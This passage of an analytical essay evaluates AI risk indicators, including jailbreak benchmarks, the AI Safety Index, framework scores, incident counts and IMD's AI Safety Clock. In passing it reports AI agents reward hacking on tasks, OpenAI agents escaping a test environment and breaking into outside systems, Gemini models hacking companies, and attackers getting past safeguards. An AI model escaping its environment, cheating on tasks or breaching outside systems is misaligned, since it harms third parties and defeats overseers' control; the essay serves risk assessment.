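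The number of attempts matters just as much. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt had a 1.4 percent chance of breaking the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a benchmark doesn't account for the fact that a company may ban a user who keeps trying. So with a 1.4 percent chance per attempt, an attacker's overall chance of success might be very low or about even, depending on how closely the company watches its users.

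Most benchmarks are also narrow. According to Yu and colleagues, 81 percent test only for known kinds of failure with set triggers, and 68 percent use single exchanges rather than longer conversations. Only 2 of the 210 are designed to find dangers that nobody had anticipated. A test that asks one model one question at a time could hardly have predicted the July 2026 break-in by hundreds of OpenAI's agents. Gray Swan's Reward Hacking benchmark comes closer because it measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent of runs, though cheating on a task is much less serious than breaking out of a test environment to cheat.

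Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are an “incomplete and unreliable basis” for judging whether a system is safe to deploy. They make ten recommendations, including that benchmark builders state which risks a test leaves out, as only 34 percent do now, and explain why one level of harm counts for more than another. They also recommend that builders add a safety margin when drawing conclusions about real use, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load.

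These are good recommendations, but some work much better for everyday harms than for catastrophes. Yu and colleagues show how a failure rate can become a sum of money by estimating a medium-sized platform's yearly liability at around $10,000, using data on how severe harms usually are. No such data exists for an AI takeover, and a single takeover would make every previous average meaningless. An index builder would therefore have to guess the severity and probability of the dangers that IMD's clock is about, which is the guesswork index makers were trying to avoid by using tests.

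### Prices, red lines and probabilities

Some publishers use measures that are easier to interpret than index points. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates how much money an attacker would need to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in July 2026, but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Dollars have a real zero and equal steps, so a safeguard that costs $200 to break is twice as expensive to break as one that costs $100. The price doesn't show how much damage the attacker could then do. Safeguards that held may also still be breakable, since the British government's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, even though safeguards were improving.

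The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a yellow line and a red line instead of a score. It assesses seven areas of risk, including cyber offence, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where routine monitoring is enough. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen its safeguards and control its release, and if it crosses the red line, the developer should stop. In the laboratory's first assessment, in 2025, every recent frontier model was in the green or yellow zone. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

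Zones suit ordinal judgements because nobody has to add the judgements up, so a good result in persuasion can't offset a bad one in biology. Developers can also tell from a zone what to do, which they can't do from a Risk Index of 33.6. But a model can become much more dangerous without leaving the yellow zone, and somebody still has to set the boundaries between zones.

A forecast is the most direct alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that shows how likely a group of leading AI models think various catastrophic events are. Using AI to forecast the danger of AI is a little circular, but a forecast such as "2 percent by 2050" at least has a meaning people can argue about.

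Researchers still lack a dependable way to turn test results into a probability like that. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions, compared two leading approaches and drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They then set out open questions and priorities for the field.

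## What do company report cards and incident counts say about risk?

Model tests take place in a laboratory, while report cards and incident counts draw on what companies and their products do outside it.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index comes out about twice a year. Its fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

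| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at, for example | Best grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for finding and handling risks | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling future AI, safety research | D+ |
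| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, positions on new laws | B+ |

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company 35 questions about practices that companies rarely disclose, such as how they test models that only their own employees use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

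Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. Each expert decided how much each of the 37 indicators should count, and did not grade the indicators individually.

To average the grades, the institute turns them into numbers, as American universities do. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on, and a plus adds 0.3 while a minus subtracts 0.3. If three reviewers give a company C+, C+ and C in a domain, its score there is (2.3 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.2. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. The institute rounds down when it converts scores back to letters, so 2.2 counts as a C although it is closer to a C+.

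This conversion spaces the grades unevenly. A D- is 0.3 points below a D, but an F is 0.7 points below a D-. A reviewer's choice between D- and F therefore changes the score about twice as much as a choice between any other two neighbouring grades.

### No grade above C+

Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades with a C+ (2.66), ahead of OpenAI (C, 2.28) and Google DeepMind (C, 2.01). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, but its online scorecard confirms the C.

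Existential safety was the weakest domain. The highest grade in the institute's table is a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine companies failed. The institute's statement that no company exceeded a C- is true but makes the grades sound better than they were. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger “sensible but entirely inadequate”. Another objected to companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because “detection is not prevention”.

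This domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, the same as information sharing. If the institute left it out, Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+. If it counted for half, Anthropic would get a C and OpenAI probably a C-. The top three stay in the same order either way, so the ranking depends less on the weighting than the grades do. If a company's weakest domain set its overall grade, as a safety engineer might prefer, no company would get above a D+.

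### Four editions

The earlier scores in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and from the July and December editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The table omits Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which joined later.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
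| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

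The three leading companies improved during the first year and have barely changed since. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026, but its score fell by only 0.03 points. In a domain with three reviewers, one reviewer who changes a C to a C+ raises the company's overall score by 0.017, so two such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+. Two reviewers had also left the panel since December, and a new one had joined.

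The method changed between editions, as did the companies. The July 2025 edition included safety-framework grades from SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, but in December the panel graded the frameworks itself. The December edition also replaced two one-off security tests with the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks and added three indicators of whether companies had signed voluntary commitments. In July 2026 the institute added serious incidents and military use. Military use counted against Anthropic, which one reviewer criticised for “questionable military engagements”.

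In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute also began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese AI regulation. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in that edition and Z.ai's almost doubled. Reviewers praised practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content, so part of the rise probably came from what the reviewers had learned rather than from changes at the companies. What they learned can't account for all of the movement in the scores, because they still had the explanation in July 2026, when both scores fell again.

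### Careful companies and dangerous models

The index grades how companies behave, not how likely they are to cause a disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best grades, and they are also the companies whose models reached real outside systems during tests in 2026. Mistral has the worst grade, but a careless company with a weaker model may well be less dangerous than a careful one with the strongest model. No indicator measures how powerful a company's models are. A company earns credit for testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon, whatever the result.

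The July grades also do not cover the escapes at OpenAI that summer or the pauses in training that followed, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has served on all four panels, wants companies to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level required of nuclear reactors, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). A letter grade, whether a C+ or an A, can't be converted into a figure like that.

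### The examiner's own views

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for binding rules on AI. It was founded in 2014 with early support from Elon Musk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), though his company xAI has received grades low enough to rule out favouritism. When the institute released the July 2025 grades, its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that self-regulation “simply isn't working” (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation.

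Some indicators reward companies for agreeing with the institute. One is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The direct effect is small, since each indicator is worth at most 0.07 points of the overall score if a reviewer weights all ten information-sharing indicators equally. Making existential safety one of the six domains has much more influence, and the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover that topic.

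The institute also chooses the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of them share its worries about advanced AI. This makes the low grades less surprising but doesn't make them wrong, and a panel of company executives would have a worse conflict of interest. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid. Publishing them would help, because outsiders can't currently tell whether a C means that all the reviewers agreed or that half gave a B and half a D.

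Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing its safeguards by further training. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and has not yet done.

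The institute acknowledges other weaknesses. It relies mostly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. It can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It has no good measure of safety culture, and it can't grade how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose this. This last gap is large because a stolen model could be among the most dangerous.

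### Twelve frameworks, in percentages

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looks only at the documents in which twelve companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. It scores each document on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The score for each criterion ranges from 0 percent (the document doesn't mention it) to 100 percent (exemplary), and the company's overall score is a weighted average.

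The results ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and expected a young industry to fall short of it, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that the company is 34 percent safe. To show what is already feasible, they also calculated a “peer ceiling” from the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent overall, three times the median.

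The Safety Index has a domain for the same documents and borrows SaferAI's four main headings, so a direct comparison is possible for five companies:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Safety Index, frameworks only, December 2025 | The same, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
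| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The main disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as “may be updated if deemed necessary”. They mark down such wording because an outsider can't check whether a company has kept a promise to consider something. The Safety Index's reviewers read the frameworks alongside other evidence and use their own judgement. Neither approach is wrong, but the percentages are more useful for finding out what a company has promised, and the letter grades for a judgement of its conduct.

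Because the scoring covers only the text of a company's framework, breaking a promise in it doesn't lower the company's percentage. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them.

Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can point to the exact score or argument. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third with 24 percent.

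Their score for Anthropic is out of date because it refers to a version of the framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The new version weakened the company's pledge to pause development, which may have been its most important promise. One reviewer for the Safety Index wrote that this retreat “has undermined safety frameworks across the board”. Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, as the reviewers admired its detail and its provisions for outside review.

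### Counting incidents

Incident counts have the advantage of recording real events. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, the AI Incident Database has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022.

People submit cases to this database, mostly from press reports, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. This review makes the records fairly reliable, but it is slow, and the collection leans towards English-language media and events that attracted a lot of attention.

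The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents with software that searches the news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and the six-month average was 326. At that rate it would collect about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database has for 2025. Both projects cover the same world, so most of the difference must come from how they collect cases.

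The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. These can be little more than statements. On 12 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to slow the development of frontier models, the monitor listed the news as a hazard twice, under different headlines. This raised the count of hazards by two, even though the agreement was a promise to be more careful. The next day the monitor added a television interview in which Dario Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet.

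Each entry counts once, whatever its size. A fake video of a Mexican influencer and a battle between naval drones in the Black Sea each count as one incident, and an AI takeover presumably would too.

Even a perfect collection of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because the count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm reaches the press. If use grew by 30 percent and the share that reaches the press grew by 20 percent, the count would rise by 56 percent (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) with no change in how often use causes harm. These growth rates are invented but plausible, and the result almost exactly matches the rise from 2024 to 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* makes a similar point about businesses, where small errors surface quickly once a system runs at scale.

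The increase would still matter, because 30 percent more people would have been harmed. Road deaths are worth counting even when they rise only because people drive more. But telling whether AI itself is becoming more dangerous requires a rate of incidents per use, and nobody has good figures for total AI use. The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news, and reports that this share has fallen. That isn't very reassuring, since more articles about AI companies' share prices would also lower it.

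The newest figures are incomplete. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026. That is 36 a month, compared with an average of 30 a month for 2025, but some of the events probably happened before the months in which editors added them. Editors also keep adding cases to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the 2025 count of 362 will probably grow. The OECD's total had reached about 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026.

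Individual cases are more useful than yearly totals for judging catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is better evidence about loss of control than a hundred fake videos, but anyone who looks only at the yearly count will miss it.

### Do published grades change what companies do?

Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to improve companies' practices when a bad reputation would make it harder to hire people or deal with regulators. They also warn that companies may make strong promises mainly to look good.

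The longest record comes from another report card, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores from 0 to 100 how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the drop may come from harder questions or the addition of less open companies, rather than from companies disclosing less. Still, such gains are fragile, because a company that was open about one model can disclose much less about the next.

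In 2025 the big companies were in the middle of that ranking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This would also explain why the leaders' scores on the Safety Index rose at first and then levelled off far below an A.

Tegmark told Axios that the Safety Index survey was “already having an impact in internal discussions” at the companies, and noted that more than half of them now answer it. He is not a neutral source, and the share that answered fell from five of eight in December 2025 to five of nine in July 2026, with Meta joining the respondents and xAI dropping out.

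The companies have not publicly credited the grades. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company continuously strengthens its protections. Google DeepMind told reporters that it would keep improving safety as its models advance. xAI replied “Legacy media lies” in what seemed to be an automated message.

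The best evidence that the index has an effect is that some companies at least partly followed the institute's advice. In July 2025 the institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By June 2026 Anthropic had published its policy, Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details, and xAI had published nothing of the kind. However, new state laws on AI were also pushing American companies to disclose more during this period. OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed that it used restrictive agreements to keep former employees from criticising the company.

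Some of the improvement in the grades comes from companies disclosing more, which doesn't in itself make their models safer. Hardin attributes OpenAI's rise above Google DeepMind in 2025 partly to greater openness, including its answers to the institute's survey. The July 2026 reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

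xAI's safety framework is a similar case. The institute had asked for a stronger version of the draft, and in December 2025 it listed the publication of the final version as progress. But Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and that Grok 4 already exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests.

A California law could make this problem worse. The state can now fine large AI developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This encourages companies to keep their commitments, but also to make them vague, because a commitment to consider something "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

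Over the past year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The panel considered this the year's most troubling change, but it barely shows in the grades. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, and Meta's went up.

The institute's most important recommendation in July 2025 was that every company publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the AGI it hopes to build. A year later, the panel found that no leading company had a credible one. It isn't surprising that grades have had more effect on whistleblowing policies, since publishing one takes little work, while nobody has solved the problem of controlling AGI. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 must have cost it far more than publishing any policy, and they came after its models had escaped rather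 than after a bad grade.

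## Can a single reading track the risk of AI?

Economists can add bread to haircuts because both have prices, and climate scientists can add methane to carbon dioxide using a conversion factor from atmospheric chemistry. *Of apples and oranges* (Saltelli, 2006) puts indices with a natural scale like these at one extreme, and quick combinations of indicators that share little more than a heading at the other. An index of AI risk would be closer to the second kind, because nobody knows how many AI office agents are as dangerous as one armed drone.

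In *Composite Indicators between Analysis and Advocacy* (2007), Saltelli also distinguishes indices that scholars build to uncover hidden patterns from those that campaigners build to win headlines. IMD's clock combines analysis and advocacy. In its December 2024 article, IMD repeated its opinion that AI needs robust regulation and also said that its systematic approach ensures the clock reflects the current state of AI. Kuc-Czarnecka, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Quantitative Storytelling in the Making of a Composite Indicator*, argue that no composite index can be neutral, because building one takes too many judgements. They accept open advocacy but object to “stealth advocacy”, which hides behind apparent objectivity. By that standard, Wade's talk of “hard data” is objectionable, though IMD's call for regulation is acceptable.

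An indicator made to promote a cause can still be a good measurement. It needs an end point that people would recognise, a reading that outsiders can reproduce, a unit of known size and inputs that don't overlap. It also has to fall when safeguards improve, and its maker has to give a range for the reading.

### Would anyone recognise midnight?

The standard guide to building indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its first step is to define what the index will measure, because “what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured”.

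IMD has defined midnight so badly that two people who disagree about AI could each cite IMD in support, as a recent case shows. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Google announced on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May. Under the looser of IMD's two definitions of UAGI, somebody could argue that midnight came in May, but the stricter definition rules this out because it also requires UAGI to be able to act in the physical world.

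Every definition of midnight that IMD has published includes the word "could", which adds to the problem. An ability to do harm may exist for months before anyone notices it, whereas actual harm leaves evidence. Midnight could therefore pass without IMD moving the hand.

IMD points out that there are many definitions of AGI. A clock could still be useful without an agreed definition, just as people can tell it is getting dark without agreeing on when night begins, but only if the experts have the same danger in mind. An expert who thinks of UAGI as something that disrupts markets might put the clock at five minutes to midnight, while another who thinks of human extinction might put it at fifty, even if they agree on every fact about today's AI. The average of their answers, 27.5 minutes, would not measure how close either outcome is.

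The end point can be defined more precisely. Metaculus lists the tests that its "weakly general" AI must pass, so two people could easily agree that it has arrived. But an AI passing those tests matters much less than people losing control of AI.

### Could somebody else get the same reading?

Outsiders can't recompute IMD's reading because the school publishes neither scores nor a rule for turning them into a reading. But a judgement can be repeatable without a formula. Figure-skating judges, for example, rely partly on taste but still usually give similar marks to the same performance.

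IMD could test its clock in the same way, by giving the same evidence to two panels that don't know the current setting. The missing formula would hardly matter if the panels chose similar times, such as 17 and 19 minutes, but if they chose 8 and 35, the published reading would mostly depend on who was on the panel. None of IMD's announcements mentions such a test.

IMD defends mixing data and opinion by arguing that it may be impossible to identify one method that is always best, so combining several is less risky. That is a sensible reason to combine assessments, but it doesn't justify keeping them private. IMD could publish each expert's answer anonymously. The OECD says transparency “must be the guiding principle of the entire exercise”, whatever theory an index is based on.

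The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index passes this test easily. The Safety Index passes half of it, because its arithmetic is public but its reviewers' individual grades are not.

### What a minute is worth

A minute doesn't have to stand for the same amount of danger everywhere on the dial. Each whole step on the earthquake magnitude scale means ten times as much shaking, and seismologists manage perfectly well because they know the rule. IMD has no rule, so the move from 29 minutes to 18 fits almost any change in risk:

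| Invented rule | Change in danger from 29 minutes to 18 |
| --- | --- |
| Danger is proportional to the minutes since 11 pm | 42 ÷ 31, or 35% more |
| Danger is inversely proportional to the minutes left | 29 ÷ 18, or 61% more |
| Danger grows tenfold every ten minutes | About 12.6 times as much |

In September 2025, IMD described the clock as "a signal of trends" and not a prediction of exact dates or events. On that view, the size of a minute doesn't matter, and the five readings since the launch show only that IMD judged the risk to have increased on four occasions.

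According to the OECD, an indicator can show the direction of change when its makers evaluate it at regular intervals. But IMD has moved its clock's hand at intervals ranging from 69 to 206 days. When the hand stands still, readers can't tell whether the team found no change or hasn't looked. The Bulletin avoids this problem by announcing a setting every January, whether or not the hand moves.

### One cause, several entries

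A measure with half the weight in an index can account for more than half the result, as Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues explain. If the measures share a common scale and vary independently, the importance of each is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent, the first measure has an importance of 0.25 ÷ 0.375, or 67 percent.

Overlap between the measures distorts the result further. Suppose an index gives 20 percent each to new models, chips, investment, business agents and deregulation, all of which IMD has cited as reasons for moving its clock. If the first three rise and fall with AI companies' spending, they act as one measure with a weight of 60 percent. By the same formula, spending then accounts for 0.36 ÷ 0.44, or 82 percent, of the movement in the index, even though the five measures have equal weights.

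Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings*, found that in most cases an index's builders could not give each measure the importance they had announced, whatever weights they chose, because the measures were correlated.

IMD can defend its use of correlated measures, because the OECD allows index builders to keep them if the correlation is a real feature of the subject. Sophistication, autonomy and execution may rise together because one new model improves all three. If the danger lies in the combination, a reading should rise with all of them. This defence doesn't justify counting chips as well as the models that companies train on them.

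### Can safeguards lower the reading?

Installing sprinklers in a timber warehouse makes it less likely to burn down, even though the amount of timber stays the same. A measure of risk has to fall when the sprinklers go in. IMD's three dimensions mostly measure AI's capacity to do harm, which corresponds to the amount of timber, so only rules and restraint could lower the clock's reading.

IMD could argue that its clock has never moved back because nothing good enough has happened. It may be right, since the Doomsday Clock hasn't moved back since 2010 either. The best news in IMD's March 2026 announcement was the EU's AI Act, but the Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. IMD noted that critics see this as a gap exactly where the risks are highest, so it had a reason to give the law little weight.

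Company promises are harder to value. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of pausing frontier development, but would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither defined what would trigger a pause or end it. If a real pause would move IMD's clock back five minutes and had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the promise would justify moving it back half a minute, which a clock that shows only whole minutes may not register.

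IMD's clock has so far moved only toward greater danger, and nobody can tell from the record whether this is because the risk has only risen or because the clock cannot move back. Scores on the Safety Index have moved both ways. For example, xAI's rose from 0.75 to 1.23 and later fell to 0.65.

### A reading without a range

The OECD's handbook recommends that people who build an index check how much it depends on their own choices by varying the weights, the formula, the treatment of missing data and the measures they include. As an example, it recalculates the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure with eight indicators, for 23 countries under different weights and formulas. Saltelli recommends changing all the uncertain choices at once, because that gives a range of results instead of a single one.

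Recalculating the Safety Index from its published letter grades for July 2026, leaving out one of its six domains at a time, gives Anthropic a score between 2.4 and 2.8, OpenAI between 2.0 and 2.3, and Google DeepMind between 1.8 and 2.1. Their order never changes, so the top of the ranking is fairly robust, at least to the choice of domains.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there, was less robust. Training slides from the European Commission (2023) quote the economist Martin Ravallion, who wrote that the bank should admit the “huge uncertainty” in the index, especially for the middle 80 percent of countries. Only the top and bottom of the ranking seemed reliable to him.

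IMD's clock shows a single time with no range. In its FAQ, IMD acknowledges that forecasting AI risk is uncertain and says it adds qualitative insights and expert opinions to provide a balanced view. More opinions may improve a judgement, but they don't show readers how uncertain it is. Because the clock's minutes don't correspond to any unit of risk, a range such as “between 12 and 25 minutes” would be as meaningless as the single reading “18 minutes”.

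Even a range of readings would probably be too narrow. *Navigating uncertainty in environmental composite indicators* warns that researchers mostly study how construction choices affect an index and much less often examine doubts about the underlying theory. The largest doubt about IMD's clock is whether there is a tipping point, and changing the weights can't show whether one exists.

### Do the indicators agree?

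If several imperfect indicators moved together, readers might trust them more than any one alone. Here is how the main ones moved from autumn 2024, or from their first reading if they started later:

| Indicator | First reading | Latest reading | Direction | When it moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMD's clock | 29 minutes, September 2024 | 18 minutes | More danger | December 2024, February and September 2025, March 2026 |
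| Doomsday Clock | 90 seconds, September 2024 | 85 seconds | More danger from all causes | January 2025, January 2026 |
| INHUMAIN.AI's clock | 10 minutes, October 2025 | 8 minutes, February 2026 | More danger | December 2025, January 2026 |
| Thompson's countdown | About 80%, September 2024 | 99% | More capability | Often, but in ever smaller steps |
| Concordia's highest Risk Index | Not comparable | “Severalfold” rise, August 2026 | More danger | Up 17–50% in the year to autumn 2025, then summer 2026 |
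| AI Incident Database | 233 incidents in 2024 | 362 in 2025 | More reported harm | Yearly totals |
| Safety Index, average of six companies | 1.25, December 2024 | 1.63, July 2026 | Better conduct | Up to 1.57 and 1.74 in 2025, then down |

The Safety Index average covers the six companies that appear in all four editions.

All but one of these indicators point towards more danger, more capability or more harm. However, Thompson's countdown, Concordia's record and the incident count could hardly have pointed the other way. When an indicator almost never falls, its direction provides little information, although the size of its rise might.

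That leaves three clocks, which all moved towards midnight. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose that, before we look at the clocks, danger is equally likely to have grown or shrunk, and that each clock moves in the right direction 80 percent of the time. If one clock moves towards midnight, the chance that danger has grown is 80 percent. If three independent clocks do, it is 98 percent. But if all three teams base their view on the same articles, the second and third clocks add no information, and the chance is still 80 percent.

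The teams read much of the same news, and some also read about each other. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent its newsletter, *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), to more than 70,000 subscribers. If IMD's 3,470 news feeds include a publication like this, a move by the Bulletin's board becomes part of the evidence for moving IMD's clock. The indices also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers the Center for AI Safety's benchmark results.

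The clocks and indices agree less well in timing than in direction. In the winter of 2025–26, all three clocks moved closer to midnight while the average Safety Index score rose to its highest point. In the summer of 2026, Concordia reported its severalfold rise and the average company score slipped, but no clock is known to have moved.

AI safety was most in the news during those months. Millar's list for July to September includes OpenAI's escaped agents, an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety, and Anthropic's report that criminals and others had repeatedly got around its safeguards. On 15 September, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the industry. IMD's clock, which is supposed to show the distance to a tipping point, was still at its March setting. Publication schedules are probably the main reason. The Bulletin announces its setting in January,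 INHUMAIN.AI seems to have stopped publishing its monthly updates, and IMD publishes when it chooses.

Even a clock updated daily would have been late, because companies decide when outsiders learn of an incident. Google's models broke into other companies' systems in May, but Google didn't announce it until September. Tang writes that OpenAI admitted in its report on its July incident that models had cheated before, and that the problem came to light only when they harmed an outside company. Some of an apparent sudden rise in danger may therefore reflect earlier incidents that have only just become public.

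Two measures of AI risk can disagree without either being wrong, because companies can become more careful while their models become more capable. The OECD recommends comparing an index with other published measures, but IMD's five readings are too few for a useful correlation. Over two years, almost any two things that grow will appear related.

### The case for a symbol

There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 15 percent may be claiming to know more than someone who says only that it is greater than last year. Experts who disagree about the level of risk can also agree about whether it is rising. If a sceptic's estimate rises from 1 to 2 percent and a pessimist's from 50 to 60, their average rises from 25.5 to 31 percent, which neither believes. A clock can show what they agree on, which is that the risk has increased.

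This is the best argument for the clocks, and the literature on indices gives it some support. The OECD describes composite indicators as a way to start a discussion, and says that an indicator's justification lies in its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) describes such indices as valuable for communication and as an input to decisions, despite their many deficiencies. The Nobel-winning economist Amartya Sen at first opposed composite indicators. According to Saltelli, he changed his mind because the United Nations' Human Development Index put his theory of human capabilities into practice. However, that index has a published formula and a theory behind it, and IMD's clock has neither.

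A symbol also needs to be specific enough to act on. Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues retell an example about vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The calls have no scale and no probabilities, but monkeys that hear the leopard call know to climb a tree. IMD gives a single reading for every kind of harm, so a bank regulator or a general can't tell from it whether to worry.

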